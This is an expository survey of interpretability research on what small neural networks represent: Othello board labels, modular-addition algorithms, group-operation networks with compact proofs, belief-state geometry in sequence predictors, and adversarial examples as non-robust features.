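In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves. Its training data were 20 million games of random legal moves, written only as the names of squares, such as C5. Nothing in the data stated that there was a board or that C5 was next to D5. After training, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with C5, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside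 its training data.

To find out whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which were small networks themselves, reduced the error to 1.7%. Their error on an untrained network was about 26%, so the probes alone could not explain the improvement. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board, and that the representation appeared to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

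The researchers also adjusted the network's activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours", which depend on whose turn it is. These were their best results at any layer:

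| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A short game shows how the two sets of labels differ. Letters stand for rows and numbers for columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5 and captures D5, which lies between C5 and E5. White plays C6 and recaptures D5, which lies on the diagonal between C6 and E4. Black then plays D6 and captures D5 again, this time between D6 and D4. Nanda and colleagues count black discs as "mine" at odd-numbered moves and white discs as "mine" at even-numbered ones.

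| Move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Black C5 | black, mine | black, mine |
| 2. White C6 | white, mine | black, yours |
| 3. Black D6 | black, mine | black, mine |

The label of the disc on E5 changes every turn, even though no player flips the disc. The disc on D5 changes colour twice but is "mine" throughout, because each time the player who moved last has just captured it.

Suppose the network stores one number for the disc, 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another for the turn, 1 for odd and −1 for even. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign and white when they differ, so a linear probe for colour fails for the same reason as in the invented knight outpost example. A non-linear probe can add the numbers and ignore the sign of the result, which gives 2 for black and 0 for white. The representation looked complicated because Li and colleagues had probed for black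 and white instead of "mine" and "yours", so their probe had to convert one into the other.

They might have missed it with linear probes alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculates how well someone could predict the board from where discs were placed, without working out any captures. The linear probe for black and white scores about 74%, which is below that baseline, so it gives no evidence that the network tracks captures. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

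Interventions did not expose the mistake. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single direction to the activations and got 0.10 errors per position, close to the 0.12 that Li and colleagues got with black and white labels. At any given move, turning a black disc white is the same change as switching it between "mine" and "yours". The earlier intervention therefore showed that the network used information about the board, but not which labels it used to organise that information.

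Representing discs as "mine" and "yours" makes sense in hindsight, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players in those terms, so one computation can serve both. Nanda and colleagues describe the original labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". "Mine" and "yours" are ordinary human concepts, so this isn't a case of an alien ontology, but one could look the same from outside. If people had had no concept of the right variable, the linear probes would have failed in the same way, and nobody would have known what to try next.

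Later work has supported the correction. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that linear probes for "mine" and "yours" also work in networks trained on several variants of the game at once, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found a linear representation of the board in single-layer networks. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tested seven language models and recovered the layout of the board without training probes on labels.

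Even the right labels do not explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues also found an unexpected direction for discs that the latest move had captured. Late in the game, the network often computes the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the whole board. It may use shortcuts then, because most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the board representation still changes its late-game predictions, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network contains several circuits for the same task.

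### Addition as rotation

Addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer trained to do this on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised its training pairs, but it learned to add the others only after about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed learning is known as grokking.

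Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It places the numbers from 0 to 112 on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, each step from one number to the next turns by k/113 of a full circle, or an angle of w = 2πk/113. The number a then has the coordinates

(cos wa, sin wa)

and b has the coordinates (cos wb, sin wb). To add the numbers, the network has to add their angles. Two school identities give the coordinates of the total:

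cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa × cos wb + cos wa × sin wb

The network then scores every candidate answer c by comparing its position on the circle with the total:

cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) × cos wc + sin w(a + b) × sin wc

If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113. Both correspond to a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the highest value a cosine can have.

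The network in the main experiment uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the number 100 makes 12 full turns and stops at 140.2°, with coordinates (−0.768, 0.640). The number 50 makes six full turns and stops at 70.1°, with coordinates (0.341, 0.940). The identities give

(−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864

(0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

These are the coordinates of 210.3°. The number 37 makes four full turns and stops at the same point, so it scores 1.

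One frequency is not enough. The number 45 stops at 207.1°, so close to the right answer that it scores 0.998. The other frequencies put it elsewhere:

| Frequency | Score of 37 | Score of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The network adds up the scores for all five frequencies. Unlike the table, it doesn't weight them exactly equally, but the right answer is still the only one that scores well on all five.

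A weighted sum of these five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the network performed much worse. When they removed everything except the five, the network's loss, a measure of its error, fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise.

People do not normally add this way, so probes for tens, units and carried digits would have been a poor place to start. People can still understand the method, since the trigonometric identities it uses are centuries old. Nanda and colleagues found the right description by looking at a pattern in the network rather than at how people add. They noticed that the activations repeated at regular intervals, and then described them as sums of waves.

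### Clock and Pizza

The identities multiply coordinates of a by coordinates of b. Nanda and colleagues showed that the network contained these products but did not fully explain how the neurons produced them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and argued that some networks use a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza. They called the algorithm described above the Clock.

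A transformer can multiply with its attention mechanism, which can let one input determine how much information to take from another. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention in some networks so that they always took the same amount from each input. Before their layer of neurons, these networks could only add. The Pizza algorithm accordingly starts with the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle:

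midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in brackets points in the direction of half the total angle. The factor in front can be negative, which reverses that direction. The neurons can deal with both problems by taking absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. This doubles the angle and gives the same result for opposite directions. The two algorithms end with different scores:

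Clock: cos w(a + b − c)

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor is a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The factor is zero for both pairs, so the network has to rely on its other frequencies.

This distinguishes the algorithms, since only in the Pizza should the right answer's score depend on the difference between a and b. Zhong and colleagues found that dependence in a network with fixed attention but not in one with ordinary attention. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. As they gradually changed the attention from fixed to ordinary, networks switched abruptly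 from the Pizza pattern to the Clock pattern. Many networks fitted neither pattern. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left for later study.

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied networks with fixed attention, which should use the Pizza. In their main example, however, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the complete output scores, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. They traced this difference to weaker waves in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency. These waves contribute most to the right answer when the Pizza's extra factor is close to zero. The network uses the Pizza mechanism and then corrects its weakness, so its outputs look like a Clock's. A formula that fits the outputs may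 therefore misdescribe the steps that produced them.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, challenge the division from the other side. They start from evidence that the input to each neuron in the first layer is approximately a sum:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The shifts φ and ψ differ from neuron to neuron. If the two shifts are equal within each neuron, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency lie on a flat disc, which is the set of midpoints in the Pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs lie on the surface of a doughnut. For the Clock, they would have to lie on a circle.

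In the network that Zhong and colleagues published as an example of the Clock, more than 99% of the variation lay in two dimensions, in the shape of a disc. Hundreds of other trained networks gave similar results, with almost no difference between fixed and ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. Their evidence comes from addition modulo 59, and their comparison of shifts covers only networks with a single layer of neurons.

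An earlier paper from an overlapping team, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), describes both kinds of network as approximating the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, a number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Each remainder leaves several evenly spaced candidates, and only one candidate fits both. Similarly, frequency 14 in the worked sum can hardly distinguish between 29, 37, 45 and 53, which are spaced 8 apart, and the other frequencies rule out all but 37.

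These corrections leave much of the original account in place. Every version includes circles, a few frequencies and scores that peak at the right answer, and the dispute is about how the network combines its two inputs. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities for modular addition, a description general enough to cover both the Clock and the Pizza.

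### Two readings of networks that combine shuffles

Addition modulo 113 forms a group, a set of operations in which any two combine to make another and each can be undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards form another group. Researchers have trained small networks to take two shuffles and identify the single shuffle that has the same effect as both in turn, and have disagreed about how the networks do it.

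*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains them through representation theory. In this branch of mathematics, a representation assigns a matrix, or grid of numbers, to each member of a group, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. (This differs from a representation inside a network.) For modular addition, the matrices can be rotations, which makes the trigonometric algorithm a special case. On this account, the network turns both shuffles into matrices, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer by how well its matrix matches the product. The main evidence is that each neuron's weights mix matrix entries from a single irreducible representation, one that does not split into smaller ones.

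*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) explains the same kind of network through cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a group divides. For example, the 24 shuffles that send the card in place 1 to the same new place form one block. The paper reports that a neuron responds in nearly the same way to every member of a block.

A hypothetical neuron shows how this could help. It checks whether two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 3. If the first shuffle moves the card from place 1 to place 4, it adds 4 to the neuron's input. If the second then moves the card in place 4 to place 3, it subtracts 4, so the sum is zero and the neuron is inactive. If the second instead moves the card in place 2 to place 3, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. The neuron is then active and counts against all 24 shuffles that move a card from place 1 to place 3. Another neuron with the signs reversed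 would be active when the sum is negative.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. They found that the matrices rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors. For shuffles of four cards, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which change places as the cards do. For five cards, they can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a set of weights has this structure exactly when it has both properties reported in the earlier papers.

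Their account also explains a puzzle from the first paper. Two of the irreducible representations for five cards use matrices of the same size, but networks learn one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that the more common one needs only five vectors and therefore 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors, while the other needs ten vectors and 100 neurons.

Interventions had not settled the dispute. The coset paper's results were compatible with its account, but Wu and colleagues got qualitatively similar results when they ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not describe. They wanted a test that an incomplete explanation would be more likely to fail.

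### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed using an explanation of a network to prove how accurate it is. Running the network on every input gives the exact accuracy without an explanation, but takes a long time. A good explanation should make it possible to guarantee a high accuracy with much less computation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

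Gross and colleagues tried the idea on 151 small networks that read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks attend far more strongly to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. Checking all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and shows an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that uses part of the explanation takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95.31%, while a shorter one takes about 2 million and guarantees 70.2%. The shorter proofs rely more on the explanation, so their guaranteed accuracy falls further wherever the explanation is only approximately true.

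Wu and colleagues applied the method to the networks that combine shuffles. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far the right answer's score is ahead of the closest wrong one. It then calculates an upper limit on how much that lead could shrink in the real network, because its scores differ from the ideal ones. If the lead is 8 points and could shrink by at most 5, the real network must be right. If it could shrink by as much as 9, the program can't guarantee the answer for that pair of shuffles, though the network may well be right.

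Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Checking every pair took 2.20 seconds per network and showed an average accuracy of 100%. The proof based on their explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. The failed proofs led them to networks they didn't understand. Many of these departed from the explanation in specific ways. For example, some lacked neurons for certain pairs of vectors.

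The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. This is limited evidence against the coset account, because Wu and colleagues had to turn a rival's informal explanation into a program themselves. They acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions, and that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation. A successful proof is much better evidence for one, because the program must give a valid guarantee whatever explanation it receives, so a false explanation can only weaken the guarantee.

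Yip and colleagues used a similar test on the Pizza networks. They explain the layer of neurons as a way of estimating the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle. With a very large number of neurons, the rectangles would add up to an exact integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a + b − c)

Here φ runs once around the circle, k stands for the angle written as w above, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. In the main example, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3–5%, but the proof could only guarantee an error below 48–70%, depending on the frequency. Much of this gap comes from errors that partly cancel out in ways Yip and colleagues couldn't calculate efficiently. They count the result as a success because the guarantee is better than nothing and takes far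 less work than trying every input.

A structure in the explanation that has no human name could shorten a compact proof just as well as one from a textbook, provided that someone could specify it precisely enough for the program to use. But someone also has to define the right answer for every input, which is easy for addition and very hard for most of what a language model does.

Size is another obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors accumulate from one part of a network to the next. When nobody knows how the errors combine, a proof has to cover the worst case, so it may guarantee nothing even if the errors' real effect is slight.

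## Sequence predictors: representations derived from the source of the data

Li and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs because those are the categories people use. Researchers who know exactly what process generated a network's training data can instead calculate which distinctions a perfect predictor would need, then look for those distinctions in the network's activations.

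The theory behind this approach is computational mechanics, which grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. It groups two histories together if every possible future is equally probable after either one. These groups are called causal states. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the ε-machine, the unique smallest model of a process in which the current state and the next symbol together determine the next state. The grouping rule amounts to an ontology for an ideal predictor that doesn't require anyone to name its categories.

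### Hidden states and belief states

A hidden Markov process has a state that observers can't see. At each step, it emits a symbol and either moves to a new state or stays in the same one. The probabilities of these outcomes depend only on the current state. An ideal observer knows these probabilities but sees only the symbols. The observer's belief state is the list of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states.

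Take an invented process with two states. At each step it stays in its state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. It then prints a letter. State 1 prints A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and state 2 does the reverse. Let Tᵢⱼ(x) be the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and prints x. For example, T₁₁(A) is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. After each letter, the observer applies Bayes' rule:

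new belief in state j = Σᵢ [old belief in i × Tᵢⱼ(x)] ÷ (the total of these sums for all states j)

Suppose the observer starts with a belief of 0.5 in each state and sees A, then B.

| Letter | Sum for state 1 | Sum for state 2 | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.400 | 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.100 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| B | 0.8 × 0.18 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.148 | 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.72 = 0.208 | (0.416, 0.584) |

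If the letters had come in the opposite order, the final belief would have been (0.584, 0.416). Counting the letters is therefore not enough.

A good sequence predictor has to distinguish between histories that lead to different futures, even when its prediction for the next symbol is the same. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeatedly outputs 0, then 1, then a random binary digit. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit is next. An observer who sees 10 can't tell whether the next digit is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases, the next digit has a 50% chance of being 0. The digit after that is certain to be 0 following 01, but has only a 25% chance of being 0 following 10.

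### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai and colleagues tested the theory on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three letters. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. Each state emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. Each letter shifts the belief roughly towards a different corner. The set of all reachable beliefs is therefore a fractal that contains three smaller, distorted copies of itself, one for each possible last letter, and each copy contains three more. Simplex (2025), a research group that works on this theory, points out that the pattern comes from how beliefs about the three-state process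 change, and is not given directly by the letter sequences or even by the process itself.

The researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next letter. They then calculated the correct belief for every possible input and used linear regression to predict the three probabilities in each belief from the final layer's 64 activations. The predicted points reproduced the fractal in fine detail. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, or a typical distance of about 0.02 from the correct point.

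A regression on 64 numbers might produce many shapes, so Shai and colleagues ran several controls. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs, it still worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also became sharper during training, so it was not just a product of the network's design.

For Mess3, the next-letter probabilities already contain most of the structure of the beliefs. A harder test used a process that prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the correct beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between next-bit predictions explained 31%. The network therefore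 retained information that it would need only later. The whole pattern appeared only in the combined activations from every layer, so someone probing one layer at a time would have missed it.

### Quantum and post-quantum descriptions

For some processes, no finite set of hidden states can reproduce the statistics exactly. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on such processes in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. "Quantum" and "post-quantum" refer to the mathematics that describes the data. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and the data were strings of symbols.

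In a classical description, the process is always in one of a fixed set of states, and a belief is a list of their probabilities. A quantum description can use a qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, whose possible states form a ball. Points on the surface represent certainty, and points inside represent uncertainty. A post-quantum description allows the possible states to form other convex shapes, including some that no finite quantum system can produce.

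These descriptions can need fewer dimensions because they only need enough coordinates to locate any point in the shape, whereas a classical description needs a separate state for every corner. A polygon would need infinitely many corners to match a disc exactly, so a classical description of a disc would need infinitely many states, but two coordinates are enough for these descriptions.

The Bloch Walk, a process with four symbols numbered 0 to 3, has beliefs that lie in a disc. Call the coordinates x and z. With the settings that Riechers and colleagues used, seeing the symbol 0 changes them to

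new x = −0.2404x ÷ (0.25 + 0.0687z)

new z = (0.0687 + 0.25z) ÷ (0.25 + 0.0687z)

The denominator is the probability the observer had assigned to seeing 0. An observer who starts at the centre, (0, 0), and sees 0 moves to (0, 0.275). The symbol 2 has the same effect with x and z exchanged, so seeing it next moves the observer to (0.275, −0.264). The coordinates can be negative, so they can't be probabilities of hidden states. An investigator who assumed the network must be tracking which of several situations it was in would have looked for probabilities that this description does not contain.

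Riechers and colleagues trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, which process symbols one at a time. They mapped the activations linearly to the predicted beliefs and compared the angles between pairs of beliefs before and after mapping. The match accounted for 99–100% of the variation for transformers and one type of recurrent network. They also mapped the activations to beliefs from a classical approximation that uses only the last three symbols, and this match accounted for 42–56% of the variation for the Bloch Walk and 36% for a post-quantum process called Moon. Untrained networks fitted the predicted beliefs poorly.

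This is good evidence that the networks learned the low-dimensional geometry, but it rules out only one classical approximation. A polygon with enough corners closely approximates a disc, so a larger classical model might have fitted much better.

The Bloch Walk result is also less surprising than it sounds, because the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief. The probability of the symbol 0 is 0.25 + 0.0687z and that of 1 is 0.25 − 0.0687z, so their difference gives z. The symbols 2 and 3 give x in the same way. A network that predicts the next symbol well must produce these probabilities, and they vary so little that a linear map from its last layer should nearly recover the belief.

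Another of their processes, FRDN, avoids this problem. It has only two symbols, *a* and *b*, so the next-symbol prediction is a single number, while the belief has three coordinates. The transformer's activations fitted these beliefs well too. But every *a* resets the belief to the same point, so the eight-symbol inputs in the experiment can produce at most 16 different beliefs, which is a small number of points to fit.

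Networks still lack the power of a quantum computer, because the number of dimensions they need to imitate one grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Riechers and colleagues calculate that imitating a 4,000-qubit code-breaking circuit would take more neurons than there are atoms in the observable universe.

### Where networks depart from the ideal observer

An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, but a transformer processes all the symbols in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues examined a single-layer transformer trained on versions of Mess3 in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025). They found that the activations between the attention mechanism and the layer of neurons formed a fractal that did not match the correct beliefs.

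They explained it by changing the theory to fit what attention can do, which is to add up separate contributions from earlier symbols:

constrained belief = starting belief + Σ (each letter's own effect on the belief, reduced with distance)

In the two-state example, seeing A raises the belief in state 1 by 0.3, and this effect shrinks to 0.24 one step later. After two As in a row, adding both effects to the starting belief of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 0.24 + 0.3 = 1.04, which is impossible for a probability. The correct belief is 0.919. In the real network, the layer of neurons reshapes the intermediate pattern into approximately the correct one.

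The amended theory also predicts when this mechanism will fail. For some versions of Mess3, a letter's effect should alternate between positive and negative as the letter gets further back in the sequence. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't produce this pattern. Networks with one head did worse on these versions, and adding a second head solved the problem. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between two fractals, because the theory predicted which parts the network would need.

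Networks can also simplify their representations by tracking independent parts of the source separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes into one stream of 432 symbols. Nothing in the data marked which part of a symbol came from which process. Tracking a joint belief about all five would take 242 dimensions, or 135 to capture 95% of the variation, while tracking five separate beliefs takes 10. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in activations, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation space. *From monoliths to modules* (2025) studies the corresponding theoretical problem of splitting an ε-machine into smaller machines that together do the same job.

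The researchers then replaced some symbols with random ones. An ideal observer can no longer treat the five processes separately, because if one part of a symbol looks very unlikely, the whole symbol may be noise, and the observer should trust the other parts less. The transformers still began by learning a separate belief about each process, even though this made their predictions less accurate. They kept these separate beliefs throughout training when there was a little noise, but gradually added dimensions when there was more. A calculation based only on ideal prediction would not have shown that the transformers start this way. The result is also a problem for SAEs, because a belief about one process usually varies in all the dimensions set aside for it and need not split into a few separate directions.

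Longer training does not necessarily remove the difference from the ideal. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as in the original experiment, and their match to the correct beliefs improved steadily. In one run of 100 million steps, the match later got worse and then seemed to level off, even though the network was still learning from perfect examples of the process. Farrugia-Roberts suggests the network may settle on a representation close to the ideal one, since a transformer of finite size can't compute the beliefs exactly.

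*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that an ideal-observer analysis doesn't predict whether or how a network will generalise to sequences it never saw in training. A network could match the ideal observer on the training data by using a shortcut that fails on new sequences.

### What a linear fit can show

The regression in these experiments is still a probe. Its labels come from a calculation instead of a person, but the researcher has to know those labels before starting. A good fit can also appear even in an untrained network.

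Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, uses four-state processes to demonstrate the problem. When the symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, a linear probe on a trained transformer accounted for 92.5% of the variation in the correct beliefs. But its error was 0.029, compared with 0.032 for a probe on an untrained transformer and 0.027 for a probe that read only the last four symbols, so the good fit was not evidence of learning. The Mess3 and Bloch Walk results are more convincing because untrained networks did much worse on those processes.

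The same paper also tested interventions by replacing an activation with the average activation for a chosen hidden state and measuring how far the network's prediction was from the correct one for that state. The distance fell from 0.785 to 0.323, but rose to 0.938 when the average for a wrong state was used. Shai and colleagues (2024) did not run a test like this, and they acknowledge not having shown that the transformer uses its belief representation for Bayesian updating.

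A poor linear fit can also be misleading. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-random-bits process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Training produced linear representations in their experiments, but the theory does not require them.

The theory would not have solved the labelling problem in Othello either. Shai and colleagues point out that a game's future depends on its past only through the current position, so the belief states correspond to board positions. Both pairs of labels describe the same positions once the turn is known, so researchers can use the theory to work out which positions the network must distinguish, but not which labels it uses. There are also far more positions than the network has dimensions, so the network would have to compress them in a way the theory does not yet specify.

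### Language models without a known source

Nobody can write down the process that generates English. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known variable to ordinary text. A language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the active direction either stayed the same, with probability 0.95, or changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller model on 400,000 of these documents.

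A linear probe on the smaller model accounted for 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction. But a probe on a control model accounted for 41% on the same documents, although that model's training text jumped between directions without following a ring. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and only a little from learning how they follow one another. The model's activations gave clearer evidence of the ring. Jerpelea averaged them for each direction and tested how well the eight averages fitted a circle in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, whereas in the control models it ranked near the middle. The circle accounted for only 38% of the variation among the averages, and Jerpelea did not intervene on the model to test whether it used the circle.

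In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for belief-like shapes in an existing model, Gemma-2-9B, without knowing what they would represent. The method groups SAE entries with related directions and checks whether their combined activity forms a triangle or a similar shape with more corners. In a first test on a small transformer trained on five known processes, it recovered all five without labels, though only roughly. In Gemma it produced 13 candidates.

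A triangle can also appear when several SAE entries cover different cases, without any mixture of beliefs. Levinson therefore tested whether position within the shape predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single entry did. Five of the 13 candidates passed on at least one of two sets of examples, and none of the three groups of randomly chosen entries did.

Levinson next pushed the model towards one corner and had another language model judge whether the resulting text matched that corner's description. The most promising candidate seemed to represent grammatical person, with corners for first, second and third person. It scored 0.419, not far above the 0.358 of the best random group, and the judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text.

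Levinson did not run this test on four of the five candidates that had passed the prediction test, because it required descriptions that the judge could recognise and those four lacked them. They included the two candidates with the strongest predictive evidence. A test that compared the change in next-token probabilities with the change predicted from the position in the shape would not have needed descriptions.

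## Image classifiers and subliminal learning: signals people cannot see

Some experiments show directly that networks use information people do not perceive. In these, researchers train one network on images they altered with the help of another network, or on text that another network wrote. They do not have to guess the relevant categories in advance, because they test what the newly trained network can do.

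An adversarial example is an input altered to make a network misclassify it. *Understanding Adversarial Examples Requires a Theory of Artefacts for Deep Learning* (Buckner, 2020) describes a photograph that a network correctly labelled a panda, but labelled a gibbon after changes to the pixels that were too small for people to see. An image altered to fool one network often gets the same wrong label from networks with different training images. One early explanation, that networks had memorised random details of their training images, does not easily explain this, because each network would have memorised different details.

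### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks make these mistakes because they rely on real regularities in photographs that people do not notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For a task with two classes, the correct label y is 1 or −1. Two quantities then describe a feature:

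usefulness = average of y × f(x)

robust usefulness = average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ

A feature is useful if the first quantity is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. A useful, non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a permitted change to the image.

Suppose a network must tell dogs (1) from cats (−1). A feature for ear shape gives the right sign for 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If permitted changes to an image can shift the feature by at most 0.2, its robust usefulness is 0.7. A feature for a faint texture gives the right sign for 90% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8, but if permitted changes can shift it by 2, its robust usefulness is −1.2. Ordinary training rewards the network for using both features. Researchers usually choose permitted changes that people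 won't notice, so whether a feature counts as non-robust depends partly on human vision.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To test their proposal, Ilyas and colleagues slightly changed the pixels in a picture of, for example, a dog until a trained classifier labelled it a cat. They then gave the picture the label "cat", although people would still see a dog. They trained a new classifier only on pictures like this and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. They ran one version with new labels picked at random for each picture and another with a fixed replacement for each class, such as "cat" for every dog.

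They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, a simplified version of a larger collection. These were the accuracies on ordinary test photographs:

| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

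Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the strongest evidence, because a classifier that had learned from what people can see in those images would label ordinary dogs as cats and get nearly everything wrong. The version with random labels is less conclusive, because the alterations might have added a little of the new class's visible appearance. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of accuracy.

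Eric Wallace objected instead that the wrong labels came from a classifier trained on correct ones, so the new classifier might simply have copied the old one, a process called distillation. Buckner reports that Ilyas and colleagues accepted this description but replied that only non-robust features could have carried the information. That is a good answer to the claim that the alterations contain nothing useful, but it does not settle whether the features belong to the photographs or to the way networks process them.

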